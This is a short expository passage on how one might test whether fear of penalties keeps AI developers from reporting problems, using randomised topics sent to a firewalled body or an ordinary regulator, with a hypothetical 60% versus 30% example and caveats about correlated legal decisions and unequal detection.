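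Testing whether fear keeps developers from reporting problems would require varying how well they are protected when they report. There are too few large developers to split into groups, but each could agree to report problems on some topics, chosen at random, to a body with a strict firewall and no power to punish, and problems on the rest to the ordinary regulator. Suppose that staff knew of 40 problems in each group of topics, and that developers volunteered 60% of the first group to the protected body and 30% of the second to the regulator. If each decision were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But one legal department might decide dozens of cases by the same rule, which would make the evidence weaker than it looked. The chance of detection would also have to be equal in both groups. Otherwise, developers might admit more problems to the protected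 body only because they expected to be caught, and the difference could be wrongly attributed to the firewall.
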